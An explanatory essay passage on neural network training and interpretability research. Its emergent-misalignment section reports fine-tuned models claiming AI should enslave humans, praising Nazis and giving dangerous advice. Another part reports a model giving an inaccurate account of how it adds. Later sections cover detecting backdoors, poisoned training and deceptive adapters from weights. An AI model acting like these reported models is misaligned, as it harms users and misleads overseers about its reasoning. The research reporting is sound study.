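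This reply is convincing at the level it describes, and it means that the recipe fixes more than one would guess from the names. But whether two networks learned "the same algorithm" depends on what someone wants to predict. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm couldn't predict that one network would fail on opposite numbers after losing some of its circles while the other wouldn't.

### Features that appear again and again

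Many features recur even when the algorithms differ. Image networks regularly develop edge detectors in their early layers, and the Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers in circles, although nobody programmed them to.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from images and another from text. To compare two such networks, researchers can take a set of captioned photographs and find, for each photograph, which others have the most similar activations in the image network. They then do the same for the captions in the language model and count how many of these neighbours match. Huh and colleagues report that more of the neighbours match in larger models. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare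 to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured with this method of counting neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the technical critique *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from chance or spurious correlations, which have more opportunity to arise as models grow.

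Other critics accept that the representations are similar but dispute what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probabilities of events in the world aren't a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that matching patterns don't show what a representation stands for. Two networks might both group photographs of cows together because both respond to the grass in them.

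Even perfect agreement between two networks' representations wouldn't show that they use the same algorithm. The main Clock and Pizza networks had almost equally circular representations of their inputs, but used those representations in different computations.

Studies that train a whole language model several times give more direct evidence about the seed's effect. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing set of open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared the models' task scores, their internal representations, and how their weights changed during training, and concluded that language modelling is "largely stable", with some exceptions. This is good evidence that a language model's general abilities don't depend on a lucky seed. The models could still differ on specially designed tests, since McCoy's BERT networks also looked stable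 until they were tested on HANS.

### Insecure code and unexpected misbehaviour

A result can also recur across training runs even though no one predicted it. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code had made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiments.

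"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. But its answers to harmless questions also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and dangerous advice. On a set of eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, so the exact rates are less certain than the contrast with the original model.

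Small changes to the data made a large difference. Models trained on secure code didn't show the same misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the model learns from the intention the answers seem to reveal, as well as from the code.

Before publishing, the team tested whether others could predict the result by showing researchers a long list of possible outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asking how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes Owain Evans, a member of the team, as saying that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that some people claimed after publication to have expected the result, and says that most of them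 probably had not.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Evans called the survey "little" and said he wasn't aware of any theory or argument that predicted the result. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. The survey was too small to establish how many experts might have guessed correctly. But everyone involved knew how fine-tuning works, and the team could read every example, so this knowledge was not enough to make the result obvious.

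The effect has since appeared with other training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found broad misalignment in 27% of answers after training on medical data, 35% after finance data and 27% after sports data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) started with four models whose original training data portrayed AI differently, and all four became misaligned after similar fine-tuning.

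Other studies found the effect less reliable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers largely explained how quickly good examples seemed to reverse the damage. Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early helps. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would, because misalignment and coding skill weren't tightly linked during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that stopping early usually prevented misalignment and preserved over 90% of performance on the intended task. The two studies covered different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

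Some researchers now try to predict the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers. They also tried different learning schedules, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model with a similarly low training loss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) estimates the risk of particular failures from the training data and the model before any fine-tuning. Its forecasts helped identify harmful examples that other filters missed, but it was unclear whether using them to edit real training data improved the model's behaviour. Why narrow training spreads so widely is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

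### Reliable and variable results

The training recipe most reliably fixes behavior that is directly tested during training. With the data, architecture and learning rule fixed, a new seed usually produces a network with nearly the same accuracy on similar data and the same answers to most individual questions. Many general features also recur, though how similar they look depends on the measure. The recipe is least reliable at fixing what a network does on inputs where several methods that fit the training data give different answers. In these cases, the seed can determine which shortcut the network uses, and a change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm with the same accuracy.

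Emergent misalignment falls between these extremes. It recurs in some models and with many kinds of data, but depends on details that seemed unimportant. An engineer who fine-tunes BERT on MNLI can expect a score of about 84% before training, but has to test the trained network to find out whether it can tell who mentioned whom.

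## Can the learned algorithm be read out of the weights?

Accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network learned, so researchers have to look inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) almost completely recovered the algorithm a small transformer uses to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7.

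The network has one attention layer, 512 hidden ReLU units and roughly 225,000 weights. It receives each number as 113 inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Nothing in these inputs indicates that 6 comes after 5, or even that the inputs represent numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

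The network uses what Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock algorithm. It starts by turning each number a into an angle, wa. The first weights produce cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that determines how far around the circle each number is from the next.

The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the two points, using the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

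cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

A full turn around the circle leads back to the same point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 when the sum is 113 or more.

The last weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network computes scores for several values of k at once, adds them up, and picks the answer with the highest total.

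The arithmetic is easier to follow on a smaller clock, such as modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2. With k = 1, each number is about 51.4° from the next, so 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 103°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for k = 1 and k = 2.

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
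|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the runners-up. Adding k = 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because the answers that come close for one value of k do worse for the other. Using several values of k matters much more with 113 numbers, since for any single k some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, each of which corresponds to a wave with a different frequency.

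The training code doesn't mention sines, cosines, circles or angles. A person could understand every line of it, and every derivative that backpropagation computed, without suspecting that the trained network would use trigonometry. The researchers discovered this when they noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves.

### Testing the account

Regular waves might be a side effect of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues derived more specific predictions. If the account is correct, the weights from the hidden units to the 113 scores should depend on just ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. These ten directions reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The hidden units' activity along each direction should also follow the formulas for the sum of two angles, and these formulas explained between 93% and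 98% of the variation.

The researchers then changed the network and measured its loss. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with the formulas that describe them | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the hidden activity along the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the hidden activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |
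| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

These results are strong because either test could have failed. The network does worse than guessing without the parts the account identifies, and slightly better than the full network with only those parts. The account isn't quite complete, since a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 hidden units well but not the other 79. A different account might also pass the same tests, as the next section discusses.

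### What the account revealed about training

Nanda and colleagues also used their account to explain grokking, the late improvement on new cases. In this network, grokking came after about 10,000 passes through the training data and made accuracy on those cases almost perfect.

The researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They calculated how well the network would do with only those frequencies, and how well it would do on its training pairs without them. The results showed three phases of training.

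For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but it relied more and more on the frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. Only then, between pass 9,400 and about pass 14,000, did its accuracy on new pairs rise sharply, as it lost the memorised answers.

The researchers attribute the later phases to weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The trigonometric method can produce the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar method never made the late improvement on this task.

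In this case, people learned something about training by reading the trained weights. They still couldn't predict when the improvement would come, and they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. The findings also don't necessarily apply to networks built or trained differently. The clock and pizza networks showed that changing the architecture can change the algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that simple networks without attention use far more frequencies than transformers do.

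Modular addition is a favourable case for reading weights, as it was for the theory of training. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that they would need to automate it for larger models.

### How language models add

Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59. They found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

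When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, through whatever changes to the weights improved its predictions. Asking a model how it works is therefore not a reliable substitute for examining its internal computation.

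In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three other models and found something closer to the modulo 113 network. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, while others go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. In the model they examined most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. The helix description takes only nine numbers, yet in some layers it fitted the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27.

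The two studies overlap. The steadily rising coordinate could supply the estimate of the sum's size, and the circle that repeats every ten numbers could supply the last digit. But the studies used different models and methods, so we can't conclude that all four models use the same algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark also identified which layers build the combined helix, but not the exact calculation those layers carry out, which is the strongest part of the account of the smaller network.

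### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues used a method that *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced to get around superposition. A transformer has attention layers and layers of hidden units called multilayer perceptrons. Ameisen and colleagues trained a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the multilayer perceptrons. The transcoder has many more units than the perceptrons, but only a few are active at a time, so each is more likely to have a single meaning. The model with the transcoder in place of the perceptrons is called a replacement model.

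The researchers then run one prompt through the replacement model and trace which features influence which others, all the way to the answer. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. To check it, they strengthen or suppress some of its features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, including the one on addition, come from that quarter. Even a satisfying graph covers only part of what the model does with one prompt. This is a much weaker result than the account of the modulo 113 network, which applies to all 12,769 pairs.

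The replacement model also uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. The transcoder imitates the multilayer perceptrons imperfectly, so the researchers add error terms, which keep the numbers correct but have no interpretation. A graph therefore misses any important step that happens in an attention pattern or an error term.

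In its research summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledges that its developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

Anthropic's researchers have kept developing such tools. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues presented one called J-Lens in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. In theories of consciousness, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many specialised parts of the mind can use. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) mention one practical difficulty with J-Lens in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. It produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes, so researchers now have more material than anyone can read.

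### Networks trained to be readable

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described weight-sparse models that are easier to read than ordinary networks. One circuit in these models closes quotation marks in computer code, where text that opens with a single or double mark must end with the same kind. In an early layer, one hidden unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another records which kind it is. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the text ends. The model then predicts the matching mark. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI prova a rendere l’IA finalmente trasparente*, Leo Gao told journalists that this is exactly the algorithm a person would write by hand, but that the model had learned it entirely by itself.

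The circuit shows that training on text can produce a neat algorithm, at least when the training method makes tangled ones harder to form. This is some evidence against Wolfram's picture of a trained network as a wall of found stones. But the readable models are slow and weak. Gao estimated that they were at best as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, although t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* notes that nobody had compared the two directly. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who wasn't involved, expected the methods to have a significant impact but doubted that they would scale to larger models with more varied tasks.

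### Language models that read weights

Reading weights by hand is slow, so researchers have started using language models to do it. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a model with three billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000. The model's first task was to predict a small network's output for a given input. When it tried to calculate a whole block of hidden units at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it reached through a shortcut that ignored the block's weights entirely. Its accuracy on new networks rose to 99% when it did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time and ordinary code handled the steps in between.

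But this was simulation, which a computer can do perfectly without a language model. A more useful test was whether the reader could find backdoors, hidden rules that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a certain trigger appears. Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities in networks, such as units that never activate, and then tested it on networks with backdoors. For one type of backdoor, it found 94% of the affected networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. It was less accurate on a mixture of four types, and its results on this mixture were worse when it had first been trained to simulate networks. Learning to carry out a network's arithmetic therefore didn't help it identify these backdoors.

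In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model not specially trained for the task, could identify what small networks did from their weights. For example, it correctly named the games that four networks had learned to play.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the experiment over three days. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The models were therefore getting information from the weights, mostly from those in the first layer. Each weight there connects to a known square on the game board, and the weights for squares that are always empty keep their small starting values. Goworek and colleagues found that people can get the same information from a simple map of the larger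 weights, which shows, for example, the row where the paddle moves in the game Breakout.

To test how much further the reading went, they trained networks on new games. In one, a player hits moles that pop up in nine holes. Astra located all nine holes and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts. But it wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the network had to choose the action "do nothing", which the game treated as a hit. In another game, an asteroid tries to crash into a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never identified the ship as the one firing, and it called the game Frogger.

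Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of language models or pairs of adapters (small sets of weights that modify a model). One of each pair had a harmful change, and Astra had to identify which one using only the raw weights and no code. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Harmful change | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples mixed into the whole training run | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned examples added at the end of training | 7 of 10 |
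| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Astra sometimes chose well, but it never determined what the harmful change did or what triggered it. In the easiest case, it found that some rarely used tokens had been trained in one model but not the other. It identified them as the trigger, although they were probably traces of the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce.

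One result resembled recovering a program from a binary. Astra can write the weights of a small network without training it, and one network it wrote plays Breakout well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate this network into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many of its units acted as on/off switches. A network trained on the same game used nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

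This result supports the comparison with compiled software only for networks that began as programs. Olah's critics could point out that an author designed the readable network, while the unreadable one came from training. The result can't show whether trained networks contain the same kind of program.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found another reason for caution: a language model reading weights can name a network's outputs from what it already knows about a dataset. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image networks without naming their training data. Claude recognised that one had been trained on CIFAR-10, whose standard list of ten categories puts vehicles in positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals in the rest. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other positions without further training. Claude still separated the outputs into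 the two groups, but it named them from the standard list, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. When it read a network that classified satellite photographs with over 99% accuracy, it concluded that the photographs showed animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) similarly found that Claude was good at recognising a familiar structure in a model but poor at saying what it was for. Claude examined three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the part of the model that copies earlier text, which Kundu had identified by measurement, but it also said each time that the model had learned English.

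Kundu also repeated an experiment in which a language model edits a smaller model's weights to make it better at mathematics. The smaller model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. In the original study, Astra removed a pattern in two middle layers, and the score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Kundu's version, Claude left the middle layers alone and changed how the last step chooses words, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. About a third of that gain came from making the choice of words more random. A large improvement after an edit therefore doesn't show that whoever made the edit has found the cause of the problem.

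Size may be a more basic limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. The game networks were larger than that, but their first layer was practically a picture of the board. These results are early and mostly come from few attempts, and in many of the tests the models had no tools. Neel Nanda said of the MIT study that Astra was surprisingly capable at old-fashioned interpretability research, and that there was nothing "spooky" about it.

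### Is full reverse engineering the right goal?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 AI Frontiers essay that the field should stop trying to recover complete algorithms. They question whether models can be compressed into short explanations, and they say that one method after another has attracted excitement and then disappointed, despite years of work by talented people. They would rather start with broad patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule.

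Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related conclusion after putting a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic used to find millions of features. In early 2025, the team reported that in its experiments the autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's activations for one specific purpose. Later that year, it announced a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it helps. Nanda, who leads the team, was behind the clearest success of full reverse engineering, but he no longer thinks it is the best use of his team's time.

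That is a reasonable judgement about priorities if powerful systems are arriving quickly, but it isn't evidence that trained networks have no readable algorithm. A probe also has a narrower use, because someone has to decide in advance what it should detect and supply labelled examples. Researchers can't use one to discover that a model adds numbers in two parallel paths, or to find a danger nobody thought to look for.

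In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao replies to the pragmatists by arguing that understanding a mechanism matters most when behaviour alone can't show what is happening inside a model, for instance when a model that behaves well may only be pretending. Networks A and B in the XOR example pose a harmless version of this problem, because they behave identically on all the training data. Gao also points out that researchers are finding smaller circuits and testing them more strictly. Much of this progress comes from models that OpenAI trained specially to be readable, but the most urgent questions concern models that nobody trained that way.

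Goworek and colleagues give the more practical reply that much interpretability work is repeated inspection, such as looking through millions of features, and that AI systems could take this over without being better at it than people. This would help answer the complaint that reverse engineering takes too much labour. But Ahmed's frogs suggest that these systems would also make many confident mistakes, so people would need a way to check their explanations.

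The field doesn't have an agreed way to do that, according to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. The paper distinguishes an explanation that merely predicts a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. It then proposes to score an explanation by adding two lengths:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The corrections are whatever someone would have to add to an explanation to recover the model's actual behaviour. "It adds numbers" is a very short explanation of Claude's arithmetic, but it needs long corrections. A full list of the weights needs no corrections but is far too long to help anyone. The paper recommends setting a limit on the errors and looking for the shortest explanation within that limit. It also requires the explanation to account for each part of the model separately, so that two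 mistakes can't cancel each other out.

A score like this would let researchers address part of the dispute by measuring how long an explanation must be to reach a given accuracy. Measuring length would still take some judgement, because the formulas for adding angles are short only for someone who has learned trigonometry.

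## Tests on systems whose program is known

When researchers report that a language model adds numbers along two parallel paths, nobody has source code to check the finding against. Researchers can, however, test the same methods on a system that people already understand completely and see whether they give the right answer.

### A processor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The Atari games console had a nearly identical one. Many of Kording's fellow neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, so he and Jonas chose a system for which they had all the data. Kording and Lillicrap later argued for understanding neural networks through their training.

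An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Each transistor lets one electrical signal turn another on or off. The map was accurate enough to run real games in simulation. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record every transistor and wire throughout, much as researchers can record every activation in a neural network.

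They then disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

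The chip's designers did not make any transistors specifically for Donkey Kong. Its transistors make up simple parts, such as adders, that every program can use. A neuroscientist who found that an animal needed a certain brain cell for one behaviour but not for two others might conclude that the cell is specialised for that behaviour. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that some of the 186 transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

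Binary addition shows how the mistake arises. The sum 1 + 2 is 01 + 10 in binary, and an adder gets 11 without carrying anything. The sum 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which needs a carry to give 10. A fault that always lost the carry would therefore break a program that starts by adding 1 and 1, but not one that starts by adding 1 and 2. The faulty part still belongs to the adder, and the second program uses it as soon as a sum requires a carry. Three programs are far too few to show what a transistor is for, even if Donkey Kong doesn't start without it.

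The other analyses had similar problems.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a state | The chip has one physical type of transistor, and the groups mix local and global wiring |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors track brightness closely | The five published examples aren't directly involved in setting the brightness |
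| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

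Some of these results are correct. For example, the fourth analysis also found that the registers influence the accumulator, which they do. But only someone who already knew the chip could tell the correct results from the wrong ones.

Jonas and Kording could describe what was missing because engineering students learn how a processor works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the right modules, carries it out and stores the result. The modules consist of smaller circuits, which consist of transistors. At each level, engineers know how the outputs depend on the inputs and can usually think of other ways to build the same part. Jonas and Kording also mention a practical test, which is whether someone understands a part well enough to replace it with an artificial one. Nanda and colleagues passed a version of this test when they replaced 433 hidden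 units of the modular addition network with formulas.

### What the games left out

The games were a poor choice for the experiment, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Each game uses many parts of the chip at once, and the simulation covered only the start of each game, with nobody playing. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors might have identified the adder. Researchers can already isolate a task this way in language models, for example by giving a model only additions.

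More basically, the analyses left out the software. The 6502 runs whatever program is in memory, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are on the game cartridges. Even perfect methods wouldn't have found the games' ladders or crocodiles in the transistors. Jonas and Kording say that their transistor removals would have meant far more if they had controlled exactly which code was running. When networks are compared to compiled software, the weights correspond to the binary, but this study examined the processor, so it isn't evidence that weights are unreadable.

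Jonas and Kording also applied each method more or less once, without using the results to form a guess and test it. They admit that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. And a brain differs from a chip that a small team designed in a few years, though they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse.

The study is still a warning for researchers who analyze neural networks, because they also rely heavily on removing parts. Removing a part can accurately answer a narrow question, but researchers can easily mistake that answer for the answer to a broader one.

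### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made a closer test possible with a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. This one works out, for each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
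prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line of the program marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selection. For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the first line into hidden units and the other two into attention, which can average information from selected positions. The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Because the correct explanation is known, anyone can compare it with what a method finds.

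Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own place in the activations, so there is no superposition. A method that relies on these properties could do well on compiled networks and then fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They tried to make the networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the activations into fewer numbers. The loss penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original network's activations at each layer. The program above needed only six numbers instead of 14. The compressed network discarded the codes for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't use.

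One program sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place, and then moving it there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original network recorded each place by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed one seemed to record it as the size of a single number. The researchers had written the program and trained the network to preserve it, but gradient descent still changed how the network represented a variable, so they could no longer treat the source code as an exact description of the network.

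*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) tests whether a model can learn to reverse Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It uses Tracr to generate many programs together with their weights, then trains the model to translate the weights back into RASP. A model trained only on compiled weights might not work on the messier weights that ordinary training produces.

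### Benchmarks with an answer key

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) combined known programs with more ordinary weights. They used a test called an interchange intervention to train new transformers to follow programs they had chosen in advance.

Suppose a program adds two numbers and then reports whether the total is over 10. For 3 and 4, the total is 7 and the answer is no. If we replace the 7 with 17, the total for 9 and 8, the answer becomes yes. We can make the same replacement in a network meant to follow this program. We run the network on 3 and 4, but give the part that should hold the total its activations from a run on 9 and 8. If the network follows the program, its answer should also change to yes. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks to pass such tests.

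The earlier version of this training never changed activations in parts of the network that had no role in the program, so those parts could still help compute the answer. Gupta and colleagues swapped activations in those parts too and penalised any change in the answer. The resulting collection contains 86 networks, and the weights the researchers examined were distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

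Eighty-five of the programs came from Tracr. The other was a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Researchers had already mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 by hand, and others had used it as an answer key for scoring methods that look for circuits. Gupta and colleagues found that interfering with one block of hidden units outside that circuit changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The original researchers hadn't studied that block, so a method that correctly included it would have scored lower.

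Gupta and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits in 16 of the new networks. ACDC swaps activations along one connection after another and discards the connections that hardly matter. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts can be switched off. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which included hand-mapped circuits, had shown no significant difference between the two.

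A third method, edge attribution patching, uses backpropagation to estimate the importance of every connection at once. It did badly, possibly because the gradients in these networks were very small. A version that averages gradients from several points did well enough that the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish it from ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to show that the two are equally good.

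Gupta and colleagues accept that the intended circuits, which serve as the answer key, may not be entirely correct. When they set activations to zero, instead of replacing them with averages or values from other inputs, some parts outside those circuits mattered. They point out, however, that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Each network is also very small and performs only one task.

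Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods mainly on ordinary language models with up to eight billion weights. The tasks included arithmetic and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

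Here m measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for "nothing" and 4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method can't rank first just by keeping more of the model. Methods that estimate each part's effect, or learn which parts to switch off, did best.

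In a second set of tests, researchers checked whether methods could find a particular variable inside a model. They changed the variable and checked whether the model's answer changed as expected. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions that behave like a variable the researcher has specified. Features from sparse autoencoders, the method that found millions of features in Claude, did no better than the model's individual units. This is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, though distributed alignment search, like a linear probe, finds only what a researcher already has in mind.

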